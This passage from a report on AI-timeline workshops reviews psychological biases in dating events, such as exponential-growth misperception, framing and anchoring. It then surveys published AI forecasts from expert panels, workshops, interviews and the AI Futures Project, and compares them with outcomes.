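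One tested remedy is to ask for calendar dates. Participants in *Memory for time* were more accurate when they gave calendar dates than when they said how long ago something happened. They preferred "time ago" answers for news, however, so a facilitator who hears "about seven years ago" should ask for a month and year. The experiment shows only that this improves dates for past events, not whether it also helps a group date future ones.

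People who lived through an event may not date it more accurately than people who didn't. In *Placing events in time*, younger and older people chose dates for famous public events that only the older group had lived through. The older group knew more facts about the events but didn't date them any better. Similarly, a veteran programmer may remember AlphaGo in detail and still misdate it by three years.

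Gaps between events are even harder to judge. *Do People Remember The Temporal Proximity Of Unrelated Events?* (2010) reports that people were very poor at judging how far apart two unrelated events were, and often just guessed. They did much better with related events, because they could often deduce the gap or remember that the two were close together. If the facilitator wants to ask about a gap directly, GPT-3 and ChatGPT are a better pair than Deep Blue and Watson Health, because OpenAI developed ChatGPT from GPT-3's successors.

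### Growth that multiplies

People are bad at projecting exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as the time horizon would if it doubled every four months. In the best-known experiment, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but nine in ten people guessed less than half of that.

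*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives the model that fitted the 1975 answers. If the series really multiplies by e^b at each step, people continued it as though it multiplied by:

- αe^(βb)

Here α was 1 or slightly higher, and β was typically below 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the pollution index seems to grow by a factor of 1.22 a year instead of 2.72, and the prediction is about 400.

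A β of 0.2 makes the doubling time seem five times longer than it is. If AI's time horizon starts at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches the 160-hour software task on the card around April 2027. Someone who misjudged the trend as badly as the people in the 1975 experiment would write September 2031. The participant who wrote January 2031 could therefore have believed that he was continuing the trend.

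He probably didn't make so large an error, though, because placing a timeline card means estimating how long it will take to reach a given point, while Wagenaar and Sagaria asked how much there would be by a given time. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, compared the two kinds of question with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. Each student read one of four versions, assigned at random, of a scenario about a country with 974 cases of a disease. The researchers asked them not to use calculators.

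| What the students read | What they had to estimate | Share who thought growth was slower than it was | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 15,000 | About 1 million |
| Cases double every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 256,000 | About 1 million |
| Cases grow 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 42% | 30 days | 30 days |
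| Cases double every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 21% | 30 days | 30 days |

Changing the question helped more than changing the units. When students estimated how long the disease would take, the median was exactly right in both versions. This favours the timeline exercise, which already asks for dates, over activities that ask how capable AI will be in ten years. The advantage shrank when the disease spread more slowly. When students estimated the time from a growth rate of 9% a day, 54% still overestimated it, compared with 28% of those given the equivalent doubling time of eight days.

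Based on this, a facilitator could write the present time horizon and a recent doubling time on the card and ask for the date again. This should wait for the second round, since a printed doubling time will pull everyone's answers towards it. The students also had an easier task than the planners, because they knew the growth rate and that it would stay the same, so they only had to do the calculation.

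Warning people about the error is much less reliable. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew that others underestimate exponential growth still drastically underestimated it. The earlier studies of teaching they cite had mixed results. According to *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, a calculator helps with the arithmetic but not with a misunderstanding of the process. Participants in that paper also strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

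Working through the steps seems to help. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Americans estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates formed a nearly straight line. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They had just lived through those days, so people can flatten past growth as well as future growth. In later studies by the same team, described in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, participants who were given extra arithmetical steps to work through made smaller errors. On a timeline, the equivalent would be to date 32, 64 and 128 hours before dating 160.

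The way a graph is drawn can improve or distort people's predictions. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people continue trends on scatterplots. People were precise with straight lines but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, whether they pointed to an answer or gave a number. They did better with a smooth curve, or with a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, showing more points made no difference, so adding past milestones to the wall probably won't correct this error.

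An older remedy is to invert the numbers so that growth appears as a decreasing series. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made considerably smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones, in both numbers and graphs. A facilitator could describe a 160-hour project as ten pieces, each as long as the tasks AI can now complete with a 50% success rate. After that task length doubles once, the project is five pieces, then two or three, and then about one. The research wasn't about AI, so we can only guess whether this would change the dates workshop participants choose.

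A late date may still be right. In these experiments, the right answer is by definition the one that continues the pattern, but outside the laboratory many things grow exponentially for a while and then level off, and it can be sensible to expect that. The participant who wrote January 2031 may explain that he expects a shortage of chips, which is a view about AI. But if he says he was continuing the trend, he has made an arithmetical error, and the facilitator can show him the correct calculation.

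### The wording of the question

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by the wording of the question. The best evidence of framing effects on the dates people give for AI events comes from a survey by Grace and colleagues, who designed it to look for them. Between 5 and 24 October 2023, they surveyed people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, offering them $50 to take part. The 2,778 who responded were 15% of those with working email addresses. The dates they gave reflect what AI researchers thought in late 2023, but the differences between versions of the question haven't become outdated in the same way.

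Grace and colleagues asked every question about dates in two ways. A random half of respondents got fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half got fixed years and estimated how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For the question about AI doing every task, the last period was 40 years, an old mistake the researchers kept for consistency.) Counting from 2023, the fixed-probabilities version gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task in 17 years, or by 2040, while the fixed-years version gave 34 years, or 2057. The fixed-years version also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

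It isn't clear which version is closer to what people believe. The researchers combined them to get 24 years, a reasonable compromise that doesn't remove the effect. The planners place their marks at fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), so they are using the form that produced earlier dates.

A facilitator can check for this on one card in the second round by asking the question in the other form too. If a planner gives the wiring robot even odds by 2033 and then a 30% chance by 2035, her answers contradict each other, and she has to decide which she meant. This check wasn't tried in the survey, where each person saw only one form to avoid confusion. It might confuse people more than it helps them, so one card is enough.

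The other gap in the survey, between 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, is much bigger but harder to interpret. The two forecasts were more than 60 years apart in all three surveys. Besides the possible confusion with adoption, the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job first may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

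Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. As a third approach, they asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years. One survey therefore produced estimates of 17, 19, 34 and 93 years from questions that sound much alike.

The series of occupations suggests shuffling each person's cards as a precaution. If everyone dates "a robot wires a new house" straight after "a robot makes coffee in a strange house", everyone's date may move the same way. Shuffling doesn't stop one card from affecting the next, but it keeps the effect from pushing the whole group in one direction. Schonger and Sele also randomised the order of their questions.

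### Numbers already in the room

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a demonstration from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

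Examples can also distort people's estimates. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe. Those who saw example odds of other unlikely events gave lower estimates than those who didn't, by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might be less easily swayed because of their expertise and training in numbers, but most workshops can't assume their participants have that background.

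The dates printed on a timeline may influence where people put events. The planners' line ends in 2045, and a planner with no firm opinion about wiring robots may choose a year well before then. On a line ending in 2100, she might choose a later one. This is an inference from experiments on anchoring, which didn't involve timelines. The facilitator can avoid this by having people write their dates on blank cards before they see the line. Schonger and Sele took a similar precaution by giving students an empty box with no units, so that it wouldn't hint at the size of the answer, although they didn't test what difference the box made.

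The first card placed on the timeline becomes an anchor for everyone else. It is more persuasive than a random anchor, such as a number from a wheel of fortune, because the person who placed it might know something relevant. If that person is also the manager, her colleagues have a second reason to agree with her.

In 2011, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates, using 144 students in Zurich in groups of twelve. The students answered factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times each. Between rounds, some groups saw nothing and others saw their fellow students' estimates. In the groups that saw them, the estimates drew closer together without becoming more accurate overall, and the students became more confident. A facilitator who looked only at the spread of estimates would have mistaken this convergence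 for learning.

This is good evidence for collecting private answers first and keeping them. It is weaker evidence against discussion, because the students saw only numbers. In a workshop, the electrician can explain why the inspectors will take three years, and the others would be right to move their dates if they believe her. The facilitator can ask anyone who moved a date what convinced them, to find out whether they had learned something new or followed the group.

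### Twelve people and one podcast

Private answers aren't independent if people got them from the same source. Suppose eight of the twelve people in the room heard the same podcast guest say that robots would do skilled building work by 2030. They would write similar dates without talking to each other, and those dates would form a convincing cluster on the wall.

A standard formula for averages shows how much this matters:

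- effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. Twelve people are worth just under four independent opinions if r is 0.2, and fewer than two if r is 0.5. Inviting more people hardly helps when r is 0.5, since even a thousand would be worth only about two.

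A facilitator can't measure r in an afternoon, but can ask people, before any discussion, to write on the back of each future card where they got the date. The group can then report "eight people around 2030, six of whom had it from the same podcast". Some people won't remember where they got a date, and some sources will have copied each other, so the count of separate sources is likely to be too high, though still better than assuming there are twelve.

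The same problem can produce two camps. If half the group reads a newsletter whose writer expects rapid progress and the other half reads one whose writer doesn't, the dots on the wall will form two clusters. Participants may be unable to say much about why they disagree, because they took their views from the newsletters. Reading both newsletters before the next session may be more useful than a longer discussion.

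### One card, four dates

People can also disagree without being biased, because they have pictured different events. In the previous section's invented results, the electrician dated the coffee robot 2028 and the course planner dated it 2033. The card doesn't say how often the robot has to succeed, so they may have had different success rates in mind.

Suppose the facilitator asks the planner to date four versions of the card:

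| Test | The planner's date (invented) |
|---|---|
| One of the best-resourced laboratories could build such a robot in under a year, if it chose to | 2029 |
| A robot does it once, in one strange house | 2030 |
| A robot succeeds in nine strange houses out of ten | 2033 |
| Shops sell a robot that succeeds in nine out of ten | 2037 |

The first version uses the definition of "feasible" from the survey by Grace and colleagues. The planner's dates span eight years, though she hasn't changed her mind. Her original date of 2033 was for a reliable robot. If the electrician was picturing a single success, their forecasts differ by two years rather than five.

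To find out why their dates are two years apart, the facilitator can change one thing at a time and ask again. If the planner's date moves when the timeline is longer, or when the facilitator asks for a probability instead of a year, the format is affecting her answer, since neither change has anything to do with robots. If her date moves when the test changes, as it did here, she is giving a date for a different event. If she and the electrician have agreed on the test and their dates stay two years apart however the facilitator asks, they probably do disagree about robots. Even then, a two-year difference might only reflect how cautious each of them felt that morning, so the facilitator would do better to use the time on a card where they are ten years apart.

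## What have AI workshops and expert panels revealed about beliefs on pace?

No AI workshop seems to have published its participants' dates for both past milestones and future events. So nobody can tell from workshop records whether people who place AlphaGo too late also expect robot electricians too soon.

The existing records are partial. A few small meetings published the range of dates their participants gave, or the timing built into the scenarios they discussed. One team interviewed AI researchers about what they expect to happen and in what order. A large panel regularly estimates dates for future events and publishes the medians. All of these cover only the right-hand half of the timeline, and most of the organisers aimed to advise on policy or risk rather than study beliefs about pace.

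### Zero to 80 years

On 10 August 2017, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, held a meeting in San Francisco about when AGI might arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) lists 22 participants. More than half came from institutes that study AI safety or threats to humanity's survival, and three worked at Google Brain or OpenAI.

Their estimates ran from 0 to 80 years, or from 2017 to 2097. The organisers had proposed starting from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. One zero came from the view that the relevant superintelligence is civilisation as a whole, people and machines together, and that it already exists. The other came from the view that some primitive form of AGI already existed in 2017. Both zeros reflect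 definitions rather than beliefs about how fast AI moves, so a facilitator who gets such answers should set them aside before calculating the spread.

Most of the discussion concerned more ordinary dates. Many participants gave significant weight to AGI arriving within 25 years (by 2042) and considerable weight to it arriving later. They also saw a small but real chance of it arriving in 5 to 10 years (2022 to 2027). Duettmann reports a trend towards shorter timeframes but doesn't say how far anyone's estimate had moved.

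The comparisons in her account tell us more about pace than the dates do. She describes three other hard problems that researchers might compare with AGI:

- Quantum gravity is waiting for a missing insight, which could take decades or come suddenly.
- Building a living cell from scratch will take many decades, and scientists understand the problem well enough to know this.
- Quantum computers could arrive within several decades if people keep refining the techniques they already have.

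Many researchers had thought of AI as combining the difficulties of the first two, but had recently begun to think it might be more like the third. Two people could write 2045 on a card with different comparisons in mind, and they should react differently to the same news. A year of steady improvement gives the person thinking of quantum computers a reason to bring her date forward, but gives the person waiting for an insight much less reason to move his.

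Duettmann also mentions an Electronic Frontier Foundation project that divided AI problems into those already solved, those solvable within five years, and those hard to solve soon. This is the closest her account comes to a timeline exercise, since it puts past and future progress on one list. She notes that such a list could make progress look slower than it will be, because it leaves out breakthroughs that would solve several problems faster.

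### When the organisers choose 2030

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a two-day workshop called AI Pathways in 2023, with about 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes the four scenarios the organisers wrote, all set in 2030.

| Scenario | What has happened by 2030 |
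|---|---|
| The Pause Perdures | Society has chosen to hold AI at about the level then expected of GPT-5 |
| Gatekeeper | An international body controls a single, arguably superintelligent system |
| Accelerando, Diminuendo | Companies had a few general intelligences by 2027, and the human population is now falling sharply |
| Crash on Takeoff | AGI arrived in 2026, another system began improving itself in 2028, and humanity is extinct |

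Three of the four scenarios have AI at human level or beyond by 2030. In the fourth, AI stops advancing because people decide to stop it. No scenario describes researchers trying hard to reach human level and failing, so a participant who expected that had no scenario that matched their view.

The scenarios weren't predictions, though. Participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 2%. They gave an 80% chance to a "moderate" catastrophe by then, meaning one bad enough for a senior politician or official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express public concern.

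They expected governments to move slowly, giving a 15% chance to restrictions on computing capacity by 2027 and a 16% chance to a treaty by 2030 in which the United States and China would let each other see their large training runs. But they thought a moderate catastrophe would speed governments up, raising the chance of US limits on computing power for training by 2025 from 10% to 30%.

The samples are very small, with five or six people answering each question on average. Aldred says the forecasts have low to moderate resilience and shouldn't be treated as fully authoritative.

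A Canadian workshop offered its participants a wider range of speeds. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the government's Privy Council Office brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa for a day. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published in 2026, set out five paths that AI capabilities could take by 2030:

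- **Stall:** AI is barely more capable than today.
- **Plateau:** it advances significantly, then slows in some key areas.
- **Fast:** rapid progress continues, and AI is much more capable.
- **Accelerating:** AI reaches or passes human level in most or all kinds of thinking, possibly because it has helped to automate AI research.
- **Exponential:** AI far surpasses people in most or all kinds of thinking.

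A facilitator could use this list and ask everyone to divide 100 points among the five paths. Two people with the same median date for AGI might divide the points very differently, for example if only one of them thinks a plateau is likely.

The five scenarios the workshop then discussed were less evenly spread. One was a stall, one had advanced AI short of human level, and three had superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose them to illustrate neglected security risks, so three out of five doesn't mean a 60% chance of superintelligence. But a participant who arrived with no view could easily have left thinking that superintelligence by 2030 was the normal case.

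Their main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence "in the coming five years". In their conclusion, they say it could take as little as one or two years. These are early dates they think governments should be ready for, not the dates when they expect AGI. It isn't clear whether the five years run from the workshop, ending in 2030, or from publication, ending in 2031.

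They call the stall unlikely, but say that even if AI capabilities froze at their 2026 level, the world would probably still see years of unprecedented change as people put existing systems to use. A participant who chose the stall could therefore still expect rapid change at work.

### Milestones without dates

A group can discuss the future of AI at length without revealing much about how fast its members expect AI to progress. In March 2023, the OECD held a panel session on how AI might progress in the medium and long term. The speakers named key advances, including quantum computing, DNA computing, specialised AI chips and federated learning, which trains a model on data kept in several places. The OECD's *AI Foresight* gives no dates for any of these advances, although the discussion of risks covered the next ten years.

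Six months later, some members of the OECD's expert group on AI futures noticed the gap themselves while discussing early results from a survey. The group had scored 131 possible risks, benefits and policy solutions from 0 to 10 for importance and for how much governments could do about them. According to the OECD summary, some members pointed out that the survey had dealt with the impact of AI much more than its speed. They said speed matters because people have more chance to respond to gradual change. The OECD replied that it would run forecasting exercises focused more on timing.

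Importance scores are a poor substitute for dates because they can hide disagreement about timing. The OECD told members to consider both how large an effect would be and how probable it was. Two members might both give a risk an 8, one because she expects moderate harm very soon and the other because he expects enormous harm in 2050.

### Twenty-five interviews

Interviews provide the best evidence that AI researchers agree more on the order of developments than on their dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) describe these interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who accepted were interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts.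 Seven worked at one of the leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described much the same sequence, in which AI first becomes very good at writing code, then takes over more of the work of AI research, and eventually does research by itself. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, and Field and colleagues report disagreement on basic questions of timing. There was broad agreement on the sequence, but not a consensus. The other eight didn't necessarily reject the sequence, since people in an open interview don't all raise the same points.

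One company researcher said that if METR's trend is real, "you can put it on a calendar". He thought AI might need another five doublings to reach a time horizon of 40 hours, which implies a starting point of an hour and a quarter. Counting from August 2025, AI would reach 40 hours around July 2028 if the time horizon doubled every seven months, and around April 2027 if it doubled every four months. Two people in a timeline exercise could therefore accept his starting point, milestone and order of events and still write dates 15 months apart because they assumed different doubling times.

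Fifteen participants also distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad. A facilitator could turn this into two cards, "AI runs an experiment that a researcher has designed" and "AI chooses which experiment is worth running". The gap between a person's two dates would show how big an obstacle they think judgement is.

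Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. One former company researcher thought the difference came from experience. He said people inside the companies remember what AI could do two and four years ago, and the objections that turned out to be false. Academics described a sceptical culture shaped by decades of unfulfilled promises about AI.

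The company researchers are looking at a few recent years of success, and the academics at a much longer history with many failures, as if the two groups had put different past cards on the wall. This is the closest these interviews come to showing that people's view of the past affects their expectations, but it rests on what participants said about themselves and each other. The study didn't test how they dated past events. The interviews also include other explanations for the groups' different expectations. Believers in rapid progress may leave universities for AI companies, the companies have investors to impress, and an academic who talks about runaway progress risks looking like a crank.

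The split is also based on few people. Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and the first author developed the categories alone, without checking whether another reader would agree. The team used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts for the chart of who saw a clear path. With seven company researchers and nine academics, a couple of sorting mistakes would visibly change the chart.

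### What the 2026 expert panel expects

Much larger numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

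To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

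Shortening this to "experts expect AGI in 2050" drops the first condition, which has the same effect as leaving the "never" cards out of a group's median. Multiplying the medians gives only a rough answer, but 80% of 50% is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The conditional chance has to reach 62.5% for the overall chance to be 50%. Linear interpolation between the experts' 2050 and 2065 figures puts that at about 2057.

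Forecasters must also predict what most panellists will agree on, and that agreement may come later than the event itself. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute question of this kind described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and had people predict the panel's later judgement. After critics pointed out an error in how it had presented the answers, the institute had to revise both *Introducing LEAP* and its main report. Predicting that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance. A person who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

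Medians also don't show how much the panel disagrees. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's answers about METR's time horizon are the most useful for studying pace because they concern a much narrower event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and when it would manage tasks of eight hours or more. The starting time horizon, on 20 April, was 1.5 hours. The last two columns of this table apply the implied doubling time formula to the medians, taking each year to mean the end of that year.

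| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Months per doubling, April to December 2026 | Months per doubling after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 | 39 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 | 20 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 | 93 |

All three groups expected much the same pace for the rest of 2026. They differed greatly about the pace after that, and the experts' answers imply that progress would slow to less than a fifth of its 2026 rate. If we count to the start of each year instead, the figures in the last column fall to about 29, 10 and 85 months. The experts and the public would still expect a sharp slowdown, but the superforecasters would expect only a mild one.

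The experts may not believe in this slowdown, because the two medians may come from different people. Some experts may also have thought of much longer tasks when they read "eight hours or more". Others may have underestimated a quantity that keeps doubling, which is the error described in the previous section. In a workshop, the facilitator could show an expert both of her answers and ask what she thinks will slow progress in 2027.

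On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes (a little below the four hours that Naam read from the chart). AI had almost reached the figure that the experts had forecast for December, with more than seven months to go.

Panellists also rated the impact AI will have had by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the 264 gave a rating within a point of their earlier one. Because the year stayed fixed, the higher averages suggest that they now expect faster change, although they could also have decided that the same technology will matter more.

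### The Curve and the AI Futures Project

By autumn 2026, some groups were discussing AI progress in terms of months. The Golden Gate Institute for AI runs The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists. Pariser (2026) wrote in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that timelines felt "uncomfortably short" across the conference.

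Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave one of the later estimates. She described a "minimum viable superintelligence" that could work alone for long periods and keep learning, though it might still be unable to braid a child's hair. She thought it would arrive "soon", perhaps in 5 to 10 years (2031 to 2036). Many others expected it sooner. One panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code at AI companies in early 2027, run most of the experiments by mid-year, and set the research agenda by year's end. Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this, and thought this cycle would begin in earnest in three to six months unless something changed.

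Pariser warns that he saw only a small part of the conference and that his own interests shaped what he noticed. Panel organisers had also set some of the dates as premises for discussion. One panel assumed that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027, so its discussion isn't evidence that the speakers had arrived at that date themselves.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its members' forecast dates for AI milestones every few months. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

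Twelve weeks later, on 10 November, they made a much bigger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers but no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

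The biggest reason was METR's 5 November report, the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without help from AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

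| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much more productive researchers say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

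The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. The first depends on METR's estimate for Anthropic and the third on Anthropic's own figures, so an unusual year at Anthropic would affect both. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted key data from their report, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that the people raising the alarm belong to a small community (two of the three it quotes are married to each other), and that even among them, most think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

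Not everyone who took METR's report seriously changed their forecasts as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He thinks many people were making changes that earlier evidence had already justified. Naam disagrees with the forecasts more fundamentally, arguing that OpenAI's data on its own research work show much slower growth between June and October than either the METR trend or the original AI 2027 scenario would predict.

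Neither The Curve nor the AI Futures Project represents AI researchers in general. The Curve attracts people who already care about where AI is heading, and the AI Futures Project is a handful of colleagues who forecast together. Their dates could still be right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months most groups, including superforecasters, had expected slower progress than occurred.

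### Patterns across the groups

Forecasts differ less on the order of events than on the dates. In The Curve's 2027 scenario, AI moves from writing code to running experiments to setting the research agenda. Most of Field and colleagues' interviewees had described a similar sequence a year earlier. Part of this agreement may come from shared reading, since Field and colleagues note that AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, had gained traction among AI researchers.

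Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. The LEAP experts gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century, although their definition requires less ability. Their definition also includes a limit on cost and requires the panel's agreement, and they answered six months before METR's report. These differences might account for several years of the gap, but most of it is probably a real disagreement about pace.

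People can disagree in this way even when they accept the same test results. In introducing a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, METR (2025) said there was still significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research would mean. Some people think automating this research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be so dramatic. A workshop that focuses on explaining METR's chart may therefore not address the main disagreement.

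People who work close to the leading AI companies often give early dates, but the pattern has exceptions. LEAP's superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting record rather than their knowledge of AI, gave earlier medians than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks. The public gave the latest median for eight-hour tasks. Facilitators can't assume that the participant who knows most about AI will give the earliest date.

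Many people also expect institutions to lag behind the technology, as the automation panel in the 1964 Delphi study did. The AI Pathways forecasters gave low odds to almost every policy they considered, and people in 17 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews worried that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. Unlike the 1964 panel, which gave dates, the recent groups mostly gave probabilities or general warnings, so their answers don't show how many years they expect governments to lag behind.

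## How have earlier dates compared with what happened?

Once a future event has happened, anyone can score its placement as with a past milestone, by subtracting the true date from the placed one. A positive error now means the participant expected AI to take longer than it did. If a planner's middle date for the coffee robot was 2033 and the event happens in 2030, her error is +3 years. Her 10% and 90% marks allow another check, since about four events in five should fall between them. This check needs many cards, because someone with well-judged marks would still miss at least two out of five events about a quarter of the time.

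If the date passes and the event hasn't happened, the placement was too early, but nobody yet knows by how much. If the date is still ahead and the event hasn't happened, the placement can't be judged yet.

### Why early scoring makes people look slow

Suppose a planner dated four cards in October 2022 and the facilitator checks them in October 2026. The third column includes dates that nobody can know yet.

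| Card | Her date | When the event happens | What the facilitator knows in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 2023 | Her date was two years too late |
| B | 2025 | 2027 | Her date was too early |
| C | 2028 | 2026 | Her date was two years too late |
| D | 2028 | 2030 | Nothing |

Her errors cancel out over all four cards. But if the facilitator scores only A and C, the events that have happened, he will conclude that she expects AI progress to come two years later than it does. Counting B as an error in the other direction helps, but still leaves two late dates and one early one. This is because he can learn that a date of 2028 was too late as soon as the event happens, but can't learn that it was too early until 2028.

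It is fairer to score the cards whose dates have passed, A and B, whether or not their events have happened. Even this rule can bias a group's results, because it selects everyone's earliest dates, which are the most likely to be too early. The cleanest method is to choose a check date in advance, ask how far AI will have progressed by then, and score every answer on that day. Scoring has to wait until then because a record test score can only rise. By October, a forecast for December may already have proved too low, but it can't yet have proved too high.

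### Todd's comparison

Todd's comparison, published on 24 October 2026, covers the previous 18 months. He took forecasts from the LEAP panel (which he had joined in August 2025), a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the AI 2027 scenario, company leaders and his own March 2025 article about whether AGI would arrive by 2030. He compared each forecast with the latest figure, and for his own formal forecasts he also checked whether the outcome fell inside the range he had given.

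He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. By his rule of thumb, what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome, according to Todd |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
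| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the average of each group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
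| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
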